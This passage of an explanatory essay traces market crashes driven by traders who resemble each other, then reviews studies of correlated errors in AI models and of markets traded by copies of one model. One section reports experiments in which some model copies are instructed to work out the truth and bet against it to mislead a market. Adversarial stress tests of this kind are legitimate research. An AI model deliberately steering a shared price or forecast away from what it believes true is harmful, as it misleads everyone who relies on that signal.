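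The task force's own figures partly support the doubters. Among large institutions trading on the New York Stock Exchange on October 19, mutual funds sold $2.2 billion of shares and portfolio insurers sold $1.7 billion. London's index had already fallen 10 percent by midday there, before New York opened. But insurers' portion of the futures sales that investigators could trace to the public rose from 14 percent on Wednesday to 43 percent on Monday. Share prices also rebounded when the suspension stopped most insurers from selling, though this is imperfect evidence because the suspension also removed the cheap futures that had been drawing buyers away from shares. Portfolio insurance probably made the crash much deeper, but it did not start the decline and may not explain most of it.

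### 1998: Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund that bet that small price differences between similar bonds would disappear. It typically bought the cheaper bond, which was often harder to sell, and bet against the more popular one. To make betting on such small gaps worthwhile, LTCM borrowed heavily, holding around $25 of assets for every dollar of its own. It had about $4.8 billion of capital at the start of 1998, according to *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long Term Capital Management*. Its early success attracted imitators, and by 1998 other hedge funds and banks' trading desks held many of the same positions.

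On August 17, 1998, Russia defaulted on some of its government bonds. Investors around the world rushed into the safest and most easily sold bonds, which widened the price differences. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) describes the loop that followed. The wider differences led to margin calls, which are lenders' demands for more collateral. To meet them, funds sold positions that few people wanted to buy, which caused further losses and margin calls. LTCM lost $550 million on August 21 alone.

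The forced-selling formula shows how little room for error LTCM had. At a leverage of 25, a fund that loses 1 percent on its assets loses a quarter of its capital, and to return to its old leverage it must sell 24 percent of its original holdings. By late September LTCM had lost about nine tenths of its capital. James Leach, the committee's chairman, spoke at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing the following year of the "extraordinary intervention" by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and 14 banks that had kept the fund solvent. The banks put in about $3.6 billion and closed the positions gradually, which avoided the forced sale that everyone with similar positions feared.

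The official accounts focused more on borrowing than on strategy. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) named the control of excessive leverage as the main policy issue, because leverage makes one institution's problems more likely to spread to others. *Long-Term Capital Management*, a report to Congress, found that banks and brokers had managed their lending risks poorly and so let the fund become too large and too indebted. It also criticized regulators for examining firms one at a time and neglecting the connections between them. The Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* stated that a position that seems safe may turn out to be very risky in a crisis. One reason is that the risk depends on who else holds the position, which a fund cannot learn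 from its own records.

### August 2007: The quantitative equity funds

In early August 2007, the next crash hit quantitative "market-neutral" funds. These funds use computer models to buy some shares and bet against others of equal total value, so that a rise or fall in the whole market should not affect them much. Some of the most consistently profitable ones lost between 5 and 30 percent, but the crash hardly showed in the main share indexes at first.

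The funds kept their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo studied the crash by simulating a simple strategy of the same kind. Every day it bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better. US rules for ordinary investors allowed leverage of 2 to 1, counting both sides of the portfolio. Khandani and Lo estimated that by 2006 a fund would have needed leverage of about 8 to 1 to earn what the strategy had earned in 1998.

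| Date | Return at 2 to 1 | Return at 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, August 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday, August 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday, August 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday, August 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund or bank trading desk suddenly closed out a portfolio of this type, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. Selling the shares it owned and buying back those it had bet against moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Those funds then cut their own positions, by choice or because they had reached their lenders' limits, and caused the larger losses of Wednesday and Thursday. Khandani and Lo called this cutting of risk "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous".

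The rebound on Friday is strong evidence for forced selling, because a real change in the shares' value would probably have had a more lasting effect on prices. The rebound also made it very expensive to sell before Friday. At 8 to 1 leverage, a fund that kept its positions the same size all week would have lost 1.7 percent, while a fund that halved them on Thursday evening would have lost about 14 percent.

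The funds held similar positions because they had learned from the same data. Anyone who searched the same price history for profitable patterns would tend to find the same ones, and many funds also managed risk with the same few commercial software packages. As more money followed these patterns, the profits shrank. The simulated strategy earned 1.38 percent a day before trading costs in 1995, but only 0.13 percent in 2007. Funds borrowed more to make up the difference. The simulated strategy had shown no visible sign of stress during the LTCM crisis in August 1998, when funds had less money in such strategies and borrowed less to invest in them.

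Khandani and Lo described their account as tentative because they had no access to the funds' records. They later used transaction data in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011) and concluded that funds had been reducing their positions throughout July. The later simulations point to a 45-minute burst of forced selling on August 1 and a longer one on the morning of Monday, August 6. From August 8, traders who normally earn money by standing ready to buy and sell also withdrew for a time.

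### May 6, 2010: The Flash Crash

The selling in the Flash Crash began with one fund company. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the joint report of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) on how it happened. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, on a day when markets were already nervous, the company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, a type of futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. It used an algorithm set to sell, each minute, 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

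High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long, were among the first buyers. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported that they built up about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, often passing them back and forth among themselves. This extra volume raised the selling algorithm's target but brought in no one who wanted to keep the contracts.

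By 2:45, buy orders had fallen to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. Many individual securities kept falling, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices that differed by at least 60 percent from those a few minutes earlier. By 3:08 the E-mini had recovered almost all of its loss.

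Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade, including the accounts involved, for that day and the three days before. The high-frequency traders' buying and selling responded to price changes in much the same way during the crash as on the earlier days. All the short-term intermediaries together, including slower market makers, never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund company wanted to sell. The price could therefore collapse without the high-frequency traders panicking or changing their behaviour, because they all kept their holdings small, as usual.

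The regulators' emphasis on one sale was controversial. Varma (2010) complained in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* that the report had impressive graphs but few convincing explanations. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", and pointed to bad economic news from Europe and a shortage of buyers before the large sale began. The data company Nanex argued that the fund company placed only orders that waited for buyers, but a later study by Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which execute immediately. In 2015 US authorities also accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel.

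The number of traders willing to hold the contracts seems to have mattered at least as much as the size of the sale. The algorithm had sold only about 35,000 contracts when trading paused, and it sold the other 40,000 while prices were recovering, so the size of the sale alone cannot explain the crash.

### Positions, exit rules and beliefs

Traders can resemble each other in their holdings, their rules for selling, and their beliefs. The four crashes involved different combinations of these similarities.

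| Crash | Same positions? | Common rule for leaving | Common belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | broadly, since insured funds held the whole market | formulas that sold after a fall | futures would be easy to sell |
| 1998 | many | lenders' margin calls | price differences would narrow |
| 2007 | many | limits on losses and borrowing | past price patterns would continue |
| 2010 | no, one large seller | intermediaries' small limits on holdings | none documented |

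Copies of one AI model share beliefs unless their private evidence differs. Their positions also depend on their mandates. A copy that invests a young person's pension and a copy that protects a farmer against a fall in the price of wheat can agree about wheat and still hold opposite positions. Whether a copy has to sell after a loss depends on how much its owner has borrowed, on what terms, and on any limits in its instructions, so a copy whose owner has borrowed nothing and told it to hold for ten years does not have to sell.

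These differences may be smaller in practice. If an owner gives no rule for selling, the copy must decide when a loss is too large, and other copies with similar instructions will probably decide much the same. Owners who want a rule may ask the model to suggest one, and thousands of them could end up with the same limit, such as selling after a 10 percent loss, without knowing it.

Shared beliefs alone do not cause a crash, and they can help prevent one. Suppose all the copies value an asset at 100, and one owner's need for cash pushes the price down to 90. Every copy with spare money should then buy, unless it takes the lower price as bad news. Hansen and Lee's copies, which mostly ignored other traders' orders, would probably have bought.

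The danger is greatest when shared beliefs lead the copies to take the same positions with borrowed money. They then have to sell together even though they all still think the asset is cheap. Differences in borrowing can limit the damage more reliably than differences in opinion. In the example of ten funds, if five had no debts, the other five would each end with 74 instead of 64, even if the debt-free funds bought nothing. The losses would be smaller still if the debt-free funds also bought at the lower price.

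A market of copies could also crash in a way these four cases do not illustrate, with all the copies lowering their estimates of an asset's value within seconds of reading the same alarming text. AI traders have done this in simulations. In 1987 and 2007, by contrast, much of the selling came from rules that ignored what shares were worth. A crash among copies could happen even if no owner had borrowed anything, and no copy would treat the lower price as a bargain, because all their estimates would have fallen.

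### Limits of the comparison

The quantitative funds of 2007 were run by separate firms that arrived at similar strategies on their own. A market can therefore become crowded without copies, and firms that never shared a model can be more alike than they realize. Copies would probably be even more alike in how they read evidence, but a fund's strategy also includes which shares to hold, how much to borrow and when to sell, and copies working for different owners may share none of these. The portfolio insurers of 1987 resemble copies that all have the same selling rule in their prompts more than they resemble copies in general.

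Outsiders helped end each of these crises. In 1987 they were investors looking for cheap shares and companies buying back their own. In 1998 they were the 14 banks. Khandani and Lo suggest that new investors may have stepped in on the Friday of the 2007 crash, and in 2010 buyers returned after a five-second pause in trading. A market in which nearly every trader is a copy would have fewer outsiders, although a large enough price fall should attract more of them if they have the money to buy.

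The four cases are also a biased sample, because they are famous for having gone wrong. Crowded trades that end quietly don't prompt official investigations. The market-neutral strategies that crashed in 2007 had been attracting money for more than a decade, and their profits had mostly shrunk gradually as more funds joined. The forced selling of August 1, 2007, ended before noon and might have gone unnoticed if the following week had been calm.

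## 2021 to 2026: Shared mistakes and prediction markets of copies

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when firms adopt a popular strategy because each expects to gain from it, all of them can end up worse off, even if nothing crashes. They studied monoculture, the reliance of many decision-makers on one model or on very similar ones. In their model, two firms each choose between their own recruiter and a more accurate algorithm available to both. Both may rationally choose the algorithm and end up with worse employees than two recruiters would have found.

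### A better algorithm and worse hires

Suppose three people apply to two firms, and each firm hires one. One applicant is excellent and worth 100 to either firm, while the other two are worth nothing. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person on its list who is still available. A recruiter ranks the excellent applicant first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and last 20 percent. For the algorithm, the figures are 70, 15 and 15 percent. Two recruiters make mistakes independently, but the algorithm gives both firms the same list.

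If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two, so they miss the excellent applicant 15 percent of the time. If both use recruiters, the first firm misses the excellent applicant 40 percent of the time. When it does, it hires a weak applicant, and the second firm's recruiter picks the excellent one from the remaining two 70 percent of the time. Both firms therefore miss the excellent applicant only 12 percent of the time.

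| Average value of a firm's hire | Other firm uses a recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a recruiter | 44 | 40.5 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5 | 42.5 |

The firms face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better using the algorithm whatever the other does, but they get 42.5 each if both use it and 44 each if neither does. Their combined total is highest, at 91, when only one firm uses it.

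Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof covers many kinds of ranking error. It requires two conditions: a firm that hires second does better with a fresh ranking than with the next name on its rival's list, and a firm does better against a less accurate rival. Suppose the algorithm improves until a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or a recruiter. By the second condition, a firm using a recruiter would do better if its rival used one too. Both firms would therefore be better off if both used recruiters than if both used the algorithm. A slight further improvement nevertheless makes the algorithm the strictly better choice for each firm.

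The losses in their worked examples are small. With three firms, the average hire was worth 0.551 instead of 0.552 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in another case the total fell by about 4 percent. Under some kinds of ranking error, sharing the algorithm does no harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

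Traders have more reason than recruiters to choose a different model from everyone else, because a trader who does can profit from the copies' shared error. But much of the harm from a bad price falls on people who use the price without trading, and no trader considers that harm when choosing a model.

### How alike are the mistakes of different models?

Choosing a different model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do this, using over 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the rates were 42 percent and 13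 percent.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even across companies and designs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly because some wrong answers are nearly right and are given mainly by good models.

They also had 20 models rank real résumés for real job descriptions, and simulated the resulting hiring. Among the markets that used language models, firms did worst when they all used the same one, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory suggests. Firms did best when they used the latest models from different companies. These models made more similar mistakes than models picked at random, but here their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

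Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, dealt with a problem in measuring similarity. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions even if they have nothing in common. Goel and colleagues therefore subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

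The similarity measure used the probabilities that models gave to each answer, so two models that were wrong in different ways did not count as alike. Among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which are trained to respond helpfully to requests. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

Tests on newer models also found shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a smaller open one was only 0.07, so a weaker model can give a more independent second opinion than a rival company's best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*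 (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 percent, though weak models outvoting strong ones may explain some of the gap.

Models from different companies have not fully converged. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared how OpenAI's and Google's models scored the same texts. Upgrading to the September 2026 models raised the correlation between their scores only from 0.91 to 0.92 on the measure where they already agreed most, and the new models' scores on another measure had a correlation of just 0.61.

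Two copies of one model still make more similar errors than two different models do. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of quantities. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. But on any single question, a model's repeated answers scattered independently around its usual answer. Reichenbach's principle predicts this pattern for a common cause, since the model and the question together explain all of the correlation.

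### Forecasts from crowds of different models

An early test of mixed crowds was encouraging. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) compared twelve models' median forecast on 31 future events with that of 925 people in a forecasting tournament. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Perfect forecasts score 0, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. The models' median scored 0.20 and the people's 0.19.

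With only 31 questions, the test could have missed a fairly large difference. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than either crowd, but its lead over the other eleven models may be partly luck on so few questions. The models also shared a bias toward yes. Their average forecast was 57 percent, but only 45 percent of the events happened.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. By the effective-number formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation probably exaggerates their shared misjudgment. If two forecasters both give a coin toss a 50 percent chance of heads, both are off by half in the same direction, but neither has misjudged the odds. Spiro also found no sign that human forecasters had absorbed the models' biases after ChatGPT appeared,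 but the test was too weak to rule out a modest effect.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, repeated the exercise with 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The questions came from Manifold, a market where people bet play money on events. A model can look like a good forecaster if its training data contain the outcome, so Douven focused on 94 questions settled after all the models' training had ended. On these, the simple average of the forecasts scored 0.313, worse than always answering 50 percent.

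A formula that weighted each model using earlier questions scored 0.241. It gave more weight to models whose errors were unlike the others', and almost ignored how accurate each model was alone. Nine models had negative weights, so the formula lowered its forecast when they raised theirs. Independent errors were therefore useful, but even the best combination barely beat always forecasting 50 percent. Human traders did much better. On a wider set of questions, each model's Brier score was 1.6 to 2.6 times that of the market price when the model's training ended. The models had to answer from memory, without searching for news.

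A mixed team of models can forecast better than its best member when the models have research to read. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, gave five models background material on 113 questions and tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among them. The best team used two forecasts from a model the researchers had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the team's score by 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy alone, but its forecasts differed more from the rest. The researchers chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on, so its advantage might shrink on new ones.

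### Ten copies in a prediction market

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of one model in a prediction market. Traders in such a market buy shares in possible answers. A share pays 1 if its answer is right and nothing otherwise, so its price can be read as the probability that the answer is right.

The prices came from the logarithmic market scoring rule, a formula designed by the economist Robin Hanson. A program sells shares in both answers to anyone who wants them. If it has sold q₁ shares of one answer and q₂ of the other, it calculates

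C = b ln(e^{q₁/b} + e^{q₂/b})

and charges each buyer the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of the first answer is e^{q₁/b}/(e^{q₁/b} + e^{q₂/b}). A larger b means that it takes more money to move the price, and Begin and colleagues set it to 100.

A trader who moves the price of the right answer from p to p′ makes a profit of b ln(p′/p), which is a loss if p′ is lower than p. Traders therefore maximize their expected profit by moving the price to the probability they believe is correct. For example, if the price is 0.5 and a trader believes the true probability is 0.7, the trader expects to earn 8.2 by moving the price to 0.7, but only 6.1 by moving it to 0.6 and 5.4 by moving it to 0.8.

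A fixed rule set how much Begin and colleagues' agents bet. Each agent named an answer and stated its confidence. If its confidence was above the price, it spent a share of its money equal to the difference, up to 95 percent. An agent with $100 and 95 percent confidence would spend $45 when the price was 0.50, which would raise the price to 0.68. A second agent with the same money, answer and confidence would then spend $27 and raise the price to 0.76. The agents were nearly always 90 to 100 percent confident, whether or not they were right.

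The traders were copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They traded for three rounds on each of 50 questions and kept their winnings from one question to the next. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each had one right and one wrong answer.

The copies' errors had a correlation of about 0.70, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market of ten chose the right answer 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for one copy alone. The margin of error was about 5 points, and other runs of the same market scored 68.0 and 70.4 percent. The market was therefore no better than a single copy, though not clearly worse, and larger markets did not help.

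| Copies | Accuracy | Error correlation ρ | Effective number of forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2% | – | 1 |
| 5 | 67.6% | 0.64 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 68.0% | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 66.0% | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 69.6% | 0.67 | 1.5 |

By comparison, a majority vote of ten forecasters who were each right 70 percent of the time, with unrelated errors, would be right about 90 percent of the time, and a vote of 40 would be right over 99 percent of the time. Adding copies of one model only makes the market more certain to give that model's usual answer.

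The correlation is probably higher on questions about misconceptions than it would be on other questions, because many models learned the same false beliefs from the same text. The copies also had no private signals, so they could pool only their separate attempts at the same question.

### The effect of preference training

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on examples of good answers. Many then use preference training, which takes pairs of answers with one marked as better and adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the better one more probable. Begin and colleagues studied a common method of preference training, direct preference optimization, by comparing versions of the same model saved before and after this stage.

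| Model | ρ before | ρ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion weights | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion weights | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

This is good evidence that preference training raised the correlation, because little else changed between the two versions. The Tulu models are more reliable cases than the Princeton model, because the Princeton model was close to guessing before preference training, and random guesses are uncorrelated.

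A higher correlation does not have to mean new mistakes. If a copy used to give the model's usual answer 70 percent of the time and now gives it 95 percent of the time, copies will match more often even though the usual answer is the same. For a price, what counts is the combined effect on correlation and accuracy. Suppose a very large crowd of copies votes, and the share of votes for each answer serves as its probability. If e is the error rate of one copy, the crowd's Brier score is

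e² + ρe(1 − e)

Preference training would worsen this score from 0.25 to 0.29 for the smaller Tulu model, even though each copy became slightly more accurate. The score would improve from 0.20 to 0.18 for the larger model, because its accuracy rose by ten points. Preference training can therefore reproduce Kleinberg and Raghavan's result, in which more accurate individuals form a worse group, but a large enough gain in accuracy prevents this.

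Begin and colleagues did not test models larger than 70 billion weights, and today's leading models are much more capable. Other studies have found similarity among leading models, which suggests that the problem persists, but those studies mostly compared different models rather than copies of one.

### Hostile traders

Begin and colleagues also added hostile copies to the market, told to work out the truth and bet against it. They compared the market with a debate in which agents read one another's answers before answering again. With five honest and five hostile agents, the debate was right 67.3 percent of the time and the market 59.2 percent. With one honest agent and nine hostile ones, the debate's accuracy fell to 44.0 percent, while the market's barely changed, at 59.6 percent. A debater spends nothing to make a misleading argument, but a trader has to spend money to move a price and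 eventually runs short.

In another version, hostile traders skipped a bet whenever the price of the right answer was above 0.65. When eight of the ten traders were hostile, accuracy rose from 55.2 to 77.2 percent. Begin and colleagues suggest that the cost of overturning a confident market deterred the hostile traders. They call the size of the effect an upper limit because the agents were so overconfident.

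The shared error may explain why the market with eight hostile traders scored higher than the markets with none, which is a further reason for caution. The program's skipping rule used the price of the correct answer, which a real trader would not know. Under this rule, the hostile copies traded mainly when the price was wrong or undecided, often because the honest copies believed a misconception. A hostile copy that believed the same misconception would bet against it and so back the right answer by accident.

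### Attempts to make copies less alike

Begin and colleagues tried mixing models, giving copies different roles, and varying their temperatures. Mixing models left errors the least correlated. Across four families of small models, the average correlation between errors was 0.68 within a model and 0.40 between models. A market of ten Llama and Qwen copies was still worth only about 2.3 independent forecasters, up from 1.4 without mixing. Begin and colleagues do not report how often this mixed market was right.

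Giving ten copies different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, cut the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy rose from 70.4 to 73.2 percent, well within the margin of error. Roles may work less well for investment decisions. Quantpedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* summarizes an experiment by Steven Edwards, who gave GPT-4o 100 investor characters with different philosophies and had each pick 50 US shares. Of the 50 most popular picks, 92 percent were also on the list from a single neutral prompt.

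Changing the sampling temperature had a large effect on correlation but did not improve accuracy. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 for all copies lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and the accuracy of a single copy from 71.2 to 69.3 percent. At 1.5, the correlation was 0.21 and single-copy accuracy was 61.9 percent. Giving each copy in a market a different temperature lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.45, and the market was right 66.0 percent of the time.

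None of these remedies gave the copies different evidence. In the simplified model of *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), giving each agent some documents the others lack makes part of its error independent.

Researchers have already run experimental markets in which copies of stronger models hold private evidence. Galanis's teams were one example. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) tested whether paying interest on long-term bets improves prices, using ten GPT-5.2 agents that each knew only their own signal. An experiment that gave such agents varying amounts of private evidence and measured the correlation of their errors would show how far giving copies different information can reduce the loss in Begin and colleagues' market.

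## 2025 and 2026: Asset markets filled with one model

The copies in Begin and colleagues' prediction market bet on questions with fixed answers. Shares, by contrast, can be resold, so a trader may knowingly overpay in the hope that someone else will pay even more. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether copies of one model do this, using a market that economists designed for people.

### A share worth 14

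In 1988 the economists Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams showed that people in a laboratory market can push an asset's price far above its value before it crashes, even when everyone knows what the asset pays. Later experiments have repeatedly produced such bubbles. In the version used with language models, each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. In every round, a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal chance, and cash earns 5 percent interest. After the last round, the experimenters buy back all the shares for 14 each.

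With these numbers, the fundamental value stays at 14 throughout. A trader who buys a share for 14 gives up 0.70 in interest each round, receives 0.70 in dividends on average, and gets the 14 back at the end. A trader who pays 28 gives up 1.40 in interest each round for the same dividends and still gets back only 14. Paying 28 therefore makes sense only for a trader who expects to resell the share before the end.

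Traders submit their orders for each round at the same time, and a program sets the price at which the most shares change hands. If the highest bid is below the lowest asking price, the program reports the midpoint between the two.

### Twenty copies at a time

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran one of the first such tests in *LLM Trading*, using six models that newer ones have since replaced. They ran three markets for each model, each with 20 copies trading for 30 rounds. All the copies had the same prompt, which stated the buyback price, and they could leave themselves notes for later rounds. For comparison, 342 people traded in 19 markets under closely matching instructions. Prices in the human markets averaged 31 and reached 102.

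| Traders | Mean squared error | Typical distance from 14 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.7 | close to 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.9 | close to 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1 | 1.8 | too low, then a recovery |
| Mistral Large | 5.7 | 2.4 | small bubble, then a fall below 14 |
| Grok-2 | 17.3 | 4.2 | bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.4 | 5.1 | steady rise, no crash |
| People (average price) | 429.8 | 20.7 | large bubble |

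The GPT-3.5 figure is doubtful, because Henning and colleagues also report that prices in the GPT-3.5 markets averaged 16.5 and hardly varied, which implies an error of about 7. Grok-2 may therefore have been the least accurate model. Either way, prices were much closer to 14 in every model's markets than in markets of people.

Prices in each market reflected how its model tended to trade. The Gemini price fell as low as 7. At that price, a share paid an average of 10 percent a round, twice the interest on cash, and would double in value at the buyback. Any trader who saw this should have bought as many shares as possible, but all 20 traders were copies of a model that apparently did not understand the task well.

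Henning and colleagues also ran three mixed-model markets, each with four copies of all six models. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them. The third had a bubble, though its peak was lower than the average for human markets. Average final wealth ranged from 669 for Grok-2 to 690 for Mistral. An agent that never traded would have ended with about 674 on average, so little money passed between the models. Three markets are too few to tell whether mixing models makes bubbles more likely.

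### The same model, a different result

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, repeated the experiment with fourteen models and 20 rounds. Their prompt went further than the earlier one by stating that the share was always worth exactly 14. Many of the markets still had large bubbles. Ouyang and Sui also ran markets with 12 copies each of two models. The table gives mean squared errors for some of the models.

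| Model | Alone | In two-model markets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.001 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.25 | 3.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 21.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.7 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 106.0 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 113.8 | 99.8 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were the two most accurate models in the earlier experiment, but their errors here were about 35 times larger, so some detail of the set-up must matter a great deal. Ouyang and Sui showed agents the prices of only the last three rounds, which may have contributed by drawing attention to the trend. A model's good result in one market is therefore weak evidence about how its copies will trade under another prompt. Updating a model can matter just as much, as it did with the two versions of Llama.

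The DeepSeek V3 copies all finished with the same wealth, as did the copies of Llama 3.3. Dividends were random, so copies with different numbers of shares would have ended with different amounts. The copies therefore probably did not trade, and the very accurate price was the midpoint between offers that nobody accepted. No-trade theorems predict this for traders who agree on what a share is worth.

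Of the seven models that were most accurate alone, six did worse in two-model markets, while five of the other seven did better. In some pairs, prices were about as wrong as when the more bubble-prone model traded alone, so the accurate copies did not always hold the price down. These copies could not borrow and could sell only shares they owned.

### How copies make a bubble

Ouyang and Sui pooled data from all the models and looked for the causes of these bubbles in the agents' forecasts, orders and notes. The agents expected recent trends to continue. When the price rose 10 percent in a round, they forecast a return over the next ten rounds about 4 percentage points higher than they otherwise would have, although the share's value never changed.

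The agents were also about 4 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the price was above the average they had paid. Investors often sell winners too early in this way, and Ouyang and Sui conclude that the models learned the bias from human writing. But their analysis treats the agents' initial shares as bought at 14, so an agent that had bought no others had a gain whenever the price was above 14, which is when selling is sensible. The effect remained when Ouyang and Sui controlled for the agents' price forecasts, but some of it may still reflect good judgment.

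Each one-unit increase in the standard deviation of the agents' forecasts was associated with about 217 more units of cash changing hands in a round. In single-model markets, the copies had the same prompt and no private signals, so their disagreement must have started with sampling noise. It could then grow as the copies built up different holdings and notes.

The notes suggest that many agents knew the price was too high. Another AI model scored the notes for twenty kinds of reasoning. When the price was above 14, the kind that increased most was planning to buy an overpriced share and sell it to someone else later. Tirole's argument against such bubbles requires traders to foresee that the others have the same plan, but nobody had told these agents that the other traders were copies.

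Ouyang and Sui then changed every agent's prompt in a market to encourage or discourage one habit at a time. The ordinary prompt gave a figure of 17.0, which appears to be an average price. The figure rose to 22.3 when the prompt encouraged trend-chasing and fell to 15.4 when the prompt discouraged it. Encouraging the idea that a new era had begun raised the figure to 22.5, and encouraging fear of losses lowered it to 14.1. Many of the other changes had little effect.

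Ouyang and Sui propose that regulators could require calming instructions in the prompts of trading AI. In the experiment, however, the instruction against chasing trends pointed agents to the asset's true value, which their prompt already gave, and nobody could give them that value for a real share.

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) used GPT-4o for every trader in a market but prompted them to play different roles, such as value investor, trend follower and market maker. The traders followed these roles closely, even when doing so lost money. Hansen and Lee's agents, by contrast, ignored their assigned characters, perhaps because "a typical human" is a vaguer instruction than "buy undervalued assets".

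Giving the agents different roles did not make the price reliable. In two of Lopez-Lira's markets, a share was worth 28, which the agents had to work out from the dividend and the interest rate. The price rose toward 28 within 15 rounds when it started at 14, but when it started at 56, it stayed far above 28, as did many of the agents' own valuations. The group included two optimists and no pessimists, which may explain part of the difference. Lopez-Lira warns that agents built on similar models could react to the same conditions in the same way and destabilize a market.

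### Predictable copies and unpredictable mixtures

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, compared one-model and mixed markets more thoroughly, using a different game. Six agents forecast the next period's price for 50 periods and earned more for accurate forecasts. A formula turned their forecasts into the current price:

price = (average forecast + 3)/1.05

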